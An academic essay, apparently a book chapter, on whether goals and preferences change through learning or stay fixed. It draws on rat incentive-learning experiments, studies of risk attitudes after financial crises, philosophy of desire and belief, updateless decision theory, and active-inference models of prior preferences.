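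From the 1980s, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine and their colleagues studied how changes in an animal's bodily needs affect its actions. In an early experiment, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and stopped both rewards, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. Sugar solution is more useful than pellets to a thirsty animal, but the rats favoured the action that had earned the solution only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

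Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, ran a similar test with different degrees of thirst. For six days, 32 rats alternated between days of severe water deprivation and days of free access to water. Half sampled a flavoured solution of sugar or another carbohydrate on their thirsty days, and the other half on their sated days. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same solution. Before the test, the experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted. During the 30-minute test, pressing the lever produced nothing. In a later session, pressing earned the solution again. The table shows the average number of presses as a percentage of those in the last training session.

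| State when sampling the solution | State during the tests | No solution available | Solution available again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% | 77% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

While no solution was available, only the group at 40% differed reliably from the rest. Rats that were no longer thirsty, but had never tasted the solution in that state, kept working for it at least as hard as thirsty rats. Once the rats could taste it again, both sated groups pressed less, relative to how much they had pressed in training, than the thirsty ones.

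All four groups knew what the lever led to, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference. The water alone cannot explain it either, since one of the sated groups kept pressing as before. Sampling the solution while sated seems to have taught the rats how little it is worth when they aren't thirsty, rather than putting them off it altogether. Rats that sampled it while sated but took the test while thirsty pressed at 66%, no less than those that had only ever tasted it while thirsty.

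They learned this before they saw the lever, and later combined it with what they knew about the lever. In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues trained 36 rats to earn one solution with a lever and another with a chain. When sated, the rats performed less of the action that had earned the solution they had previously sampled while sated.

Dickinson and Balleine called this process *incentive learning*. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), they argued that an animal has to learn an outcome's value in a given state, such as hunger or thirst, by experiencing the outcome in that state. The state does not act directly on what the animal will do to obtain the outcome. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a new food and then made them hungry. They pressed no harder than rats that were still well fed, unless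 they had already eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the effect for a reduction in hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice. The psychologist Robert Rescorla later published evidence that tasting is not always necessary, so there may be exceptions.

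These results fit the evidence test well. Suppose the solution is worth 10 to a thirsty rat and 3 to a sated one, and that neither number changes. This is a state-dependent utility, like Beth's for coins in the rain. People have such utilities too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* mentions that warmth is more pleasant when we are cold, and coolness when we are hot. A rat that has drunk the solution only while thirsty acts as though it were worth 10 in every state, until tasting it while sated corrects that estimate.

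Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report that after an illness has turned rats against a food, they keep working for it until they taste it again and find it disgusting. The illness changes what the rat likes, but the rat learns of the change only when it next tastes the food. An observer who recorded only when the rat stopped working would date the change in what it likes too late.

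### A cue that became attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, found that what rats wanted changed before they had tasted anything new. They trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. Each time, a tube then delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. After at least 50 training trials, the rats turned away when they saw the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which signalled sugar, while a third lever signalled nothing.

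The experimenters then injected drugs that left the rats short of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the salt lever without salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed it, nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the lever's position before it came out. The rats behaved the same way towards the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made the rats more active.

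When the salt solution arrived later that day, the rats licked their lips and paws, as rats do for pleasant tastes, 40 times as often as before. That night they drank about 21 ml of weaker salt water, compared with less than 3 ml in their normal state. Several days later, once their sodium had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again. They had drunk weaker salt water in the meantime, but their latest experience of the concentrated solution had been pleasant.

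The rats already knew that the lever signalled salt, and they had had no opportunity to discover that they would now like it. Of the three ways in which a want can change, that leaves only a change in the rats themselves. Robinson and Berridge describe it with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving aside rewards further in the future, the motivational pull of a cue is

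pull = r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ (kappa) represents its current bodily state. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull equals the learned value. If r is −2 and the shortage raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4 and the pull becomes about 2. Past experience determines r, but the change from repulsion to attraction comes entirely from κ.

A defender of fixed utilities can reply that the rats had always valued salt during a shortage. When their bodies signalled a shortage, they came to value salt as much as they always had on that condition, which is how derived desires change. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a common assumption in psychology and biology that evolution makes certain outcomes inherently good or bad for an animal, and that some of these values depend on the animal's state. This assumption gives the reply some support.

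Advance orders settled a question of this kind for the two café customers, Hana and Iris. But a rat cannot order ahead, and nothing it does before its first sodium shortage shows that it has any attitude to salt during one. The rule that makes salt attractive to an animal short of sodium is probably innate and constant, but a fact about how rats work is not the same as a desire that each rat has had all along.

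### Two values for one outcome

An online post, *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, points out that these results seem to conflict. The salt rats behaved as if they knew salt would be good in a state they had never been in, but rats in the incentive-learning experiments behaved as if they did not know that a sugar solution is good when they are thirsty.

Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to the kind of behaviour. Approaching a cue is a Pavlovian response, a reaction to a signal for something important, and a change in bodily state can alter it directly. Pressing a lever to get something is a goal-directed action, which depends on the value the animal has stored for the outcome. That value changes only when the animal consumes the outcome again. Robinson and Berridge also draw this contrast and cite earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium failed to perform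 actions that would have earned them salt.

If this is right, a rat short of sodium can find a salt cue irresistible and still do nothing to earn salt. A single utility for salt might fit the rat's lever pressing or its approaches to cues, but it could not fit both. Every decomposition assumes that an agent has one utility function, so this problem arises before the question of which function is correct.

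Even basic appetites may depend on learning. Burton and Balleine describe experiments in which young rats deprived of food looked for it only if they had eaten while deprived before. The experimenters found the same for thirsty rats and water. So even if every adult of a species has a want, we cannot assume that the want is fixed.

Separate systems for wanting and valuing would also explain the coffee drinker who no longer expects to enjoy coffee but wants it as much as ever. Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an outcome gives, from "wanting", the pull of that outcome or its cues. The two normally occur together, but some addicts crave a drug intensely after it has stopped giving them any pleasure. Their craving is neither a belief that the drug will be enjoyable nor a desire derived from that belief.

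### Living through a crash

People can report their expectations, which should make it easier to tell what they have learned from how they have changed. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether living through poor stock-market returns makes people take fewer financial risks. They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated an average of the returns over each person's lifetime. The weight on the return from k years ago was proportional to

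(age − k)^λ,

with λ estimated from the data. If λ is 1, last year's return makes up 1/15 of a thirty-year-old's average but only 1/30 of a sixty-year-old's. The estimates did give recent years more weight, though returns from decades earlier still had some influence.

People who had experienced lower returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and the shareholders among them invested less of their money in shares. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age, survey year and household characteristics. People surveyed in the same year could look up the same stock market history, so someone who learned only from that record would have no reason to give extra weight to the years she had lived through.

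People with worse experiences were also more pessimistic about future returns, which suggests that part of the effect comes from their beliefs. These people are learning, but they give too much weight to what happened to them. Their stated willingness to take risks is harder to interpret. Someone who says she avoids financial risk may dislike uncertainty, or she may think risky investments usually turn out badly.

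Later work found evidence that attitudes to risk change as well. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They asked the clients to choose between a certain sum and a gamble with equal chances of €10,000 and nothing. Clients became much more cautious after the crisis, although the question stated the odds, so pessimism about the stock market should not have affected their answers. In a separate experiment, students who had watched a scene from a horror film were more averse to risk than students who had not, although the film contained no information about the gamble.

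Fear might affect people roughly as a sodium shortage affects rats, by changing how strongly an outcome attracts or repels them without teaching them anything about it. But fear might also draw their attention to the worst outcome, or make them doubt the odds they have read. And a frightening film is a poor model for effects that last for decades.

Andersen, Hanspal and Nielsen (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, compared people who had lost money in a bank failure with people whose relatives or neighbours had. They examined what each person did with an inherited portfolio, because an heir has to make a new decision about how much risk to take. Personal losses made people take less risk, while other people's losses had little effect. Ordinary learning can't easily explain this difference, because a bank's failure provides much the same information whoever loses money. But a personal loss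 may also distort beliefs more than a neighbour's loss does, so the result doesn't show that tastes changed.

### When information changes beliefs but not policies

An experiment can also give people only information. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, showed randomly chosen Americans information about income inequality and taxes, partly tailored to their own incomes. The information greatly increased their concern about inequality but only slightly changed their views on most taxes and benefits. But support for raising the estate tax roughly doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

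These people's political goals may respond to evidence even if their views on a tax stay the same. A preference for a tax is usually a derived desire, and it depends on more than how bad inequality is. Suppose a woman values reducing inequality at 10, gives a new tax one chance in ten of achieving it, and puts the tax's drawbacks at 3. The tax has an expected benefit of 1 to her, so she opposes it. If the information raises the value she places on reducing inequality to 15, the expected benefit rises only to 1.5, and she still opposes the tax.

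Kuziemko and colleagues found signs of such a gap. Many respondents distrusted the government and did not connect their concern about inequality with the policies meant to reduce it. The fact about the estate tax, by contrast, concerned the policy itself. The experiment therefore shows that changing one belief may not be enough to change a derived desire. It does not show whether these people's ultimate desires would have changed if they had also changed their minds about the government.

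### Learning from disappointment

Peter Railton thinks that desires themselves can learn. His chapter in *The Nature of Desire*, edited by Lauria and Deonna (2017), describes a law graduate who joins a leading New York firm, becomes a partner ahead of schedule, and then finds that "this isn't the life I want after all". The usual explanation is that only her beliefs have changed. She wanted a satisfying life throughout, but wrongly believed that a partnership would give her one.

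On Railton's account, a desire for something includes a favourable feeling towards it, which produces both an expectation that it will be satisfying and a motivation to pursue it. The feeling grows stronger if the experience is better than expected and weakens if it is worse. Belief has a parallel structure, with confidence in place of the favourable feeling. Railton grants that desires are not true or false, but points out that degrees of confidence, such as a credence of 0.7 in rain, aren't either. People can still learn by revising them.

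We can write a simple version of this process as

new expectation = old expectation + α × (felt reward − old expectation),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the lawyer expects a reward of 10 from each year as a partner, each year gives her 4, and α is 1/4, her expectation falls to 8.5 after one year and about 7.4 after two. It keeps moving towards 4, and her desire weakens with it.

The same rule can describe a belief about a fixed quantity. Suppose she treats each year as a sample of how satisfying the job is, and gives her original expectation as much weight as one year's experience. Her estimates after one, two and three years are then 7, 6 and 5.5, which is what the rule gives with α equal to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. If α stays constant instead, recent years count for more, as they should when the quantity may be drifting. So we can't tell from the rule whether she is revising a desire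 or a belief about her satisfaction.

Railton takes from Hume a better argument that desires differ from beliefs about value. People who are fully convinced that a distant good is greater often still prefer a lesser good close at hand. Their beliefs about value are correct, but their desires are out of proportion to those beliefs. If experience later corrects such a desire, the correction is not a change in what the person believes.

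That argument shows that a desire can still need training after a belief is right. It doesn't show that experience can teach anyone a new ultimate goal, because training might only bring the desire into line with what the person already cared about. Railton does think adults acquire ultimate desires they lacked as infants. He counts this as learning only when the change responds to relevant evidence and the new desire corresponds to something of genuine value. An advertisement can make a watch seem desirable without either condition being met. The buyer's disappointment may later correct the desire, but only if she notices that the watch is what disappointed her.

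### Rewards as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), who research the theory of agents, start from the idea that people do not fully know their own values. They propose in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about those values, much as it treats signals from the eyes as evidence about the world.

To apply this to the lawyer, suppose she starts with a credence of 0.8 that she values the life of a partner. A year that feels empty has a probability of 0.2 if she does and 0.6 if she doesn't. After one such year, her credence is

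(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57,

and after two it is about 0.31. She then learns that a thyroid disorder would have made both years feel empty whatever she valued. The likelihoods are now equal, so her credence returns to 0.8.

The rule based on disappointment has no such step, so it would leave her expectation at about 7.4 until better years raised it. We can therefore distinguish a desire that learns from one that experience merely changes, because only learning takes account of why a reward felt as it did. The assistance-game robot passed a similar test when it found out that the human had run out of wire. Wentworth and Lorell use the same reasoning to explain why people may refuse to stimulate their own reward circuits. Someone who knows that an electrode caused a reward has no reason to treat that reward as evidence of what she values.

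A belief about values also needs something to be right or wrong about. In a companion piece, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not exist, but a reader can still be right or wrong about him. Similarly, a person's rewards may fit together as if they came from one set of values, even if no part of her brain contains such a set.

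The comparison works as long as the rewards follow a stable pattern. But suppose ten years at the firm make the lawyer more competitive, and the work begins to feel rewarding. If she assumes that her values are fixed, she will conclude that she valued competition all along. An observer could describe Jo's changing taste for kombucha in the same way. We would need to know both the new rewards and what produced them to tell whether the lawyer discovered her competitiveness or acquired it.

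### Can every new taste be an old one?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended fixed tastes much more broadly in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that people share the same stable tastes, and that apparent changes come from differences in circumstances, skills and information. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), examine two of the hardest cases for this proposal, heroin addiction and fashion.

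Stigler and Becker treat heroin as a means of producing what they call euphoria. As someone uses heroin, she needs more of it to produce the same euphoria, so euphoria costs her more, but her demand for it hardly falls as the cost rises. Suppose she wants 10 units of euphoria a day. If a dose at first produces 10 units, then 5 and later 2.5, she needs one dose a day, then two, then four. Her use of heroin quadruples, but her taste for euphoria doesn't change. Similarly, someone who bought jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s but wouldn't wear one later may have wanted social distinction all along and needed different clothes to get it.

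Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with fixed tastes may fit the behaviour and still be wrong about the person. They treat preferences as real mental states, and think people can acquire or lose even ultimate preferences, which they call *fundamental*. In their example, Rory prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Happy hours with a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* may have caused this preference, but the preference doesn't follow from anything else Rory prefers.

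They also appeal to what we know about the brain. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference intact. Growing up, pregnancy, brain damage and lack of sleep may change fundamental preferences too. Anyone who holds that tastes are fixed has to explain why none of these has the effects we would expect.

The evidence about wanting and liking makes the heroin case harder for Stigler and Becker. An addict who gets no euphoria from the drug has no reason to buy it for euphoria, whatever the price. Stigler and Becker could add relief from withdrawal to the things heroin produces, but each addition takes away some of the simplicity that was their theory's main attraction. Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosophers Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List make similar points. If every change of taste were really new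 information, an agent would need beliefs about an implausibly large number of fine distinctions.

Even so, Strohmaier and Messerli think it is often worth looking for a fixed taste, because it is too easy to explain any puzzling choice by saying that someone's preferences changed. For example, if the incentive-learning experiments had not included groups of rats that had sampled the solution in different states, a fall in lever pressing would have looked like a change of taste.

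### Choosing to become someone else

People sometimes choose an experience knowing that it may change what they want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such choices create a special problem for decision theory. Paul's main example is having a child. It teaches people what being a parent is like for them, which they could not have learned any other way, and it may change what they care about most.

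Hana's first taste of kombucha might involve only the first of these. But a woman who values having a child at 5, and is sure she would value it at 9 once she had one, is in Iris's position and must expect the child to change her. In Paul's view, though, people often cannot assign a value to parenthood beforehand, so they have no present number to compare with the later ones.

This limits what a changing value can track. A rat's appetite for salt follows its need for sodium, which exists whether or not the rat wants salt. The value a rat learns for a sugar solution depends on how the solution tastes when the rat is in a given state. The lawyer's desire may follow how satisfying her work is. But if having a child creates the mother's new concern for family life, she could not have discovered that concern beforehand, though she could have correctly believed that it would develop. If the value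 of family life doesn't depend on what she wants, she might also have been wrong about it, but her new concern would be evidence of that mistake only if it responds to that value.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide without such a fact. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the utility that should guide a decision is a weighted average of the utilities a person has at different times, including those she would have if she chose differently. Suppose the woman values remaining childless at 7, and would go on doing so if she had no child. If she gives her future self a weight of w, having a child is worth

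(1 − w) × 5 + w × 9 = 5 + 4w,

and remaining childless is worth 7. She should have the child if w is more than 0.5.

The calculation assumes that 9 for the mother and 7 for the woman she is now are on the same scale. That is as hard to establish as how much a coin is worth to Beth in rain compared with dry weather. The calculation also needs a value for w, and Pettigrew does not think that rationality requires everyone to use the same weights. Other parents can tell her what they came to care about, and she might correct the 9 after hearing them, but they cannot tell her how much weight to give the wishes of someone she has not yet become.

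## Beliefs that evidence does not move, and goals stored as probabilities

So far the difficult cases have been goals that seem to learn. The evidence test also includes the claim that observation updates beliefs. This claim faces a problem even in the case of Ann, who conditionalizes perfectly.

### What stays fixed in an ideal Bayesian

When Ann hears a dry forecast, her credence in rain falls from 0.5 to 0.1. She calculates this from her old credence and the two likelihoods of a dry forecast, 0.1 before a wet afternoon and 0.9 before a dry one. The forecast doesn't change those likelihoods, but they are about the forecaster and could be wrong, so most people would call them beliefs.

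Ann could be less sure of these likelihoods. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Either the forecaster is skilled and has the usual likelihoods, or he is guessing and announces rain half the time regardless of the weather. Ann hears a rain forecast, and it rains. A skilled forecaster predicts rain before a wet afternoon with probability 0.9, and a guessing one with probability 0.5, so her credence in his skill rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. Her overall probability for a rain forecast before a wet afternoon rises from 0.7 to about 0.76. This overall probability changes as a derived desire does, but the 0.9 and 0.5 it is calculated from stay fixed, like ultimate desires. Ann could doubt those as well, but however many layers of doubt we add, the calculation still ends in numbers that evidence does not change.

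Her starting odds are fixed in a similar way. They remain a factor in all her later odds, although enough evidence can outweigh them. Certainties don't change at all. If P(X) is 1, then P(X given E) is 1 for every E that the agent thinks possible, and a credence of 0 stays at 0 for the same reason. A walker who gives zero credence to snow in July will conclude that a white hillside is covered in hail or blossom, however long she looks at it.

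The evidence test therefore identifies an agent's current credences between 0 and 1, but not everything in the agent that represents the world. An observer who finds a state that no evidence changes cannot yet conclude that it is a utility.

### Choosing a policy once

Some theoretical agents never change the probabilities that guide their actions. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, evaluates policies instead of single acts. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy relative to the agent's prior.

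An updateless Ann would compare four policies, using her starting credence of 0.5 and the usual likelihoods.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 2.5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 1 |
| Take it after a rain forecast, leave it after a dry one | 2.75 |
| Leave it after a rain forecast, take it after a dry one | 0.75 |

She adopts the third policy, so she acts just as the ordinary Ann does. Afternoons with a dry forecast contribute 0.65 to the total if she takes the umbrella and 0.9 if she leaves it. Dora, who updated her utilities instead of her credences, compared the same two figures. The updateless Ann changes neither her probabilities nor her utilities, and only her act depends on the forecast.

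Even an agent's stated predictions can work this way. In one of Dai's examples, an AI has to announce the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy announces 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. The AI evaluates its policy with a prior that never changes, although a listener would take these numbers for credences that respond to evidence.

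Updateless agents and ordinary ones behave differently in counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that reliably predicts choices, tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega never errs, a policy of paying leaves the agent with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. An agent that conditionalizes on heads compares $0 with $100 and refuses, although before the toss it would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

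After seeing heads, the updateless agent still gives tails a weight of 0.5, but it is odd to call this a belief that the coin may have landed tails. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of what such weights mean. They could be credences about which possible world is real or, if all of them are real, about which one the agent is in. They could measure how real each world is. Or all the worlds could be real, and the weights could measure how much the agent cares about each one. Dai leans towards the last account because any choice of prior seems arbitrary, and arbitrariness is less of a problem in values than in beliefs.

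A commenter objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, and that people might as well care only about worlds where their wishes come true. Dai replied that people don't care that way. If they learned that every possible world was real, they probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests they already care more about simple worlds.

That conduct also fits people who believe that the world is orderly, and asking them for predictions would not show which explanation is right. Suppose the AI with the urn cared three times as much about worlds in which the first ball is red. To maximize its weighted score, it would announce 3/4 for that ball, just as it would if it believed the odds were 3:1. Under the evidence test, the AI's fixed prior would be a goal, as Dai holds. But Ann's likelihoods would be goals too, so the test's agreement with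 Dai is not much support for that view.

Never updating also has practical drawbacks. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an updateless agent does well in clearly defined problems that its prior makes likely but, in some senses, does not learn. Some theorists therefore propose agents that allow certain changes in their probabilities without fully updating. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski writes that it is unclear what prior an updateless agent should have in real life, including which mathematical truths the prior should contain.

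### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Michael Smith intended his formula to describe ordinary people, in whom a contrary perception tends to remove a belief but not a desire. Sobel and Copp give examples of people who don't fit it. Fred is sure that it won't rain, even as black clouds approach and he agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole admits that the problem of evil makes it appear that there is no God, but she still believes in God. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. By the formula, none of these convictions is a belief. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but when they start losing, she stops wanting it and switches to a more successful team. By the formula, her desire looks like a belief.

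A defender of Smith can say that every belief has a tendency to give way, but that something may block it, just as sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with it. Law (2007) rejects this reply in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. A teacher who measures two equal lines and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion still believes that the lines are equal, and we have no reason to think that this belief has any tendency to give way. Similarly, Sobel and Copp point out that an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to think the road is wet.

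Law's example of a fickle desire comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that women in India rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggested that the women were content with poor health because they knew health care was less available to them. Law concludes that their desire for good care had disappeared. But they may have kept the desire and lowered their standard for what counts as good health. The ratings would then reflect a change of belief.

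The obvious fix is to say how beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. Fred is then at fault for ignoring the clouds, and the driver is right to ignore the puddles. Law accepts this version but thinks it amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to the evidence. It also doesn't show that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire, because the same state can be subject to both evidential and practical reasons. If someone offers you a fortune for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it.

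Sobel and Copp object to the repair for two reasons. First, it makes the definition of belief circular, because to treat something as evidence against *p* is already to believe that it counts against *p*. Second, it gets the explanation backwards, because beliefs ought to follow evidence in virtue of what beliefs are, so the norm cannot be what makes them beliefs.

The circularity also affects an observer who uses the evidence test to identify an agent's beliefs. To say that the walker conditionalized on the forecast, the observer must assume that she heard and understood it, which already attributes a belief to her. Even an experimenter who plays the forecast, and so knows what sound reached her ears, must make this assumption.

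Hope may satisfy both halves of Smith's formula. *A State of Besire* (2021) gives the example of Brown, who believes that he will get a raise until his boss tells him he won't, but may go on hoping until he sees his next pay check. His hope survives strong evidence, as a desire would, but not conclusive evidence. The paper uses a second example to argue that hope is more than a desire combined with a belief that the outcome is possible. Alex and Vera each have a lottery ticket, want to win and think it unlikely. Alex hopes to win, but Vera thinks the odds are too low for hope. However, they may differ only in attention, since Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy.

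### A capacity that something can block

Delusions are an extreme case of resistance to evidence. A patient known as J.K. claimed to be dead. When researchers asked whether she could feel her heart beat, she said she could, but that in her case this was not evidence of being alive. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs, while others conclude that beliefs need not respond to evidence.

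In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) holds that a person believes something only if she is able to revise it when she has strong evidence against it, using the mental mechanisms and skills she already has. She need not be inclined to revise it. Helton argues that people are rationally obliged to revise beliefs that conflict with strong evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot. Someone whose affection for a friend stops her from believing that the friend is a thief still has this ability, because she still has the mechanisms she would need.

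The view implies, surprisingly, that a person can stop believing something that guides her actions and reasoning as before. Sheryl believes that the farmers' market is on Fridays until a brain lesion leaves her unable to revise that one opinion. The market moves to Sundays. She reads the flyers, hears the news from friends and even visits on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that her opinion is no longer a belief. But evidence cannot change Ann's certainties about the forecaster either, and if we stopped calling them beliefs, we would lose much of the explanation of her choices.

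In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021), Flores argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence, but that it is masked by other factors, such as strange perceptual experiences, a wish to keep the delusion, and ordinary cognitive biases. One patient, LU, believed that she was dead. Clinicians asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, and she said that her grandmother had closed eyes and did not move. LU admitted that she was moving and talking, and became less certain. Within a week, the delusion seemed to have gone. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang describes how, during a similar delusion, she avoided evidence that she was alive, which would be puzzling if the evidence could have had no effect.

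A mask can explain any failure to respond to evidence, so the claim that patients keep the capacity to respond needs support from cases in which someone does respond. LU's recovery is good support because it followed a conversation about the evidence. A recovery on medication would be weaker support, since the drug might have restored the capacity instead of removing a mask, though Flores thinks patients are unlikely to lose the capacity and then regain it.

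Certainties are a harder case for this account. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores suggests that credences of 0 and 1 either are not beliefs or are irrational to hold. Neither option fits Jim's arithmetic. Helton handles it better by allowing that a person trivially has the ability to revise a view if there could be no evidence against it.

Some psychologists give factors besides evidence a larger role. *Why and When Beliefs Change* (2023) proposes that people compare the benefits of an old belief with those of a new one, including how each makes them feel, and that only some of these benefits depend on accuracy. Flores would treat the other benefits as masks. But if those other benefits govern belief generally, reward shapes beliefs as well as desires.

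### Whether desires have the same capacity

If a capacity to respond to evidence is enough for belief even when it is masked, desires might count as beliefs too, so Flores offers a test to exclude other attitudes. An attitude towards *p* is not a belief if someone could receive evidence about *p*, with nothing masking her capacity to respond, and still fail to revise the attitude rationally. Imagining is not believing, because a teacher marking essays can keep imagining that she is on a tropical holiday while looking at the essays. The walker's desire for an umbrella is not a belief either, because it persists after the walker sees an empty umbrella stand.

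The result is different if the relevant evidence is about whether an umbrella is worth having. A forecast of sun removes the walker's desire for one, so the walker has a capacity to respond to such evidence. This is the right kind of evidence on Alex Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons. Gregory could then say that a coffee drinker who craves a third cup, though she knows it will make her sick, also has this capacity, but her craving masks it. This would answer McCormack's objection, but it would also make it harder to use any stubborn desire as evidence against Gregory's view.

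On Hume's view, no fact counts against an ultimate desire, such as the walker's dislike of getting wet. If the relevant evidence is about what is worth wanting, there is no evidence against her dislike, so it never fails to respond to contrary evidence and passes the test as trivially as Jim's arithmetic does. Helton and Flores can accept this, since they give only a necessary condition for belief. But to apply their condition to an attitude, we must first know what the attitude represents, and so what would be evidence against it.

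Flores also excludes attitudes that change only through repeated association, because a single piece of evidence can overturn a belief. By this standard, the disappointed lawyer's credence about her values responds to evidence, since news of a thyroid disorder restores it in one step. A desire that each bad year only weakens does not respond to evidence in this sense.

### Goals written as probabilities

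Some models represent an agent's goals as probabilities. In *active inference*, a theory used in neuroscience and robotics, an agent perceives and acts to make its observations less surprising under its model of the world. The model includes *prior preferences*, probabilities that serve as a utility function. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that they bias the model so that reaching a preferred state seems less surprising. Designers can define them over observations or, as in the grid-world experiments in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), over states such as the agent's location.

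Suppose a walker can end up dry or soaked, and her prior preferences give these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The value of an observation o is log P(o | C), where C stands for her preferences. Using natural logarithms, staying dry is worth about −0.11 and a soaking about −2.30. She is sure to stay dry with an umbrella, and she expects a soaking half the time without one. The expected values are

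taking it: −0.11

leaving it: 0.5 × (−0.11) + 0.5 × (−2.30) = −1.20.

She takes the umbrella. The full theory adds a bonus for acts likely to be informative, but the bonus would not change this choice.

We can write any utility function over a finite list of outcomes this way, by making P(o | C) proportional to e raised to the outcome's utility. The walker's preference odds of 9:1 correspond to a utility difference of log 9, or about 2.2.

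She therefore has two probabilities for getting soaked without an umbrella. The 0.5 is a prediction that a forecast would change, while the 0.1 is a preference that can guide her only if it stays fixed when things go badly. If she instead treated the 0.1 as an estimate of how often she gets soaked, based on the equivalent of nine dry walks and one wet one, ten more wet walks would raise it to 11/20, or 0.55. She would then slightly prefer getting soaked to staying dry, and would have no reason to take the umbrella.

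The evidence test classifies this walker's probabilities correctly, even though some researchers call both of them beliefs. But her preference is a goal because of how she uses it, not because it is fixed. Another walker might have a fixed credence of 0.9 that she will stay dry without an umbrella, and utilities of 10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for a soaking. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it. The first walker also has a fixed probability of 0.9 for staying dry, but she takes her umbrella because she uses that probability to rank outcomes rather than to predict them.

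### Preferences learned from what happens

Prior preferences can change. In *Active inference* (2019), Sajid and colleagues removed an agent's preferences and let it learn new ones from its observations in a simulated world containing a hole and a Frisbee. Such agents could learn to seek either the Frisbee or the hole. The environment gave no signal that one outcome was better, so what counted as a reward depended on what the agent had learned to prefer.

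*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives a rule for this kind of learning. The agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds the learning rate, α, each time it observes that outcome. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. Suppose α is 1 and the counts for the hole and the Frisbee both start at 1. If the agent falls into the hole three times, the counts become 4 and 1, and the preferences become 0.8 and 0.2. The hole is now worth log 4 (about 1.4) more than the Frisbee.

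When α is 1, a statistician could use the same rule to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The preferences respond to observation just as that estimate would, so the evidence test would classify them as beliefs. But there is no fact about whether the hole is worth seeking, so the preferences can't be right or wrong about it. The agent's own movements also determine what it learns. If it goes to the hole first, its preference for the hole rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if it goes to the Frisbee first, it falls to 1/3. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms for reward learning, this process is riggable.

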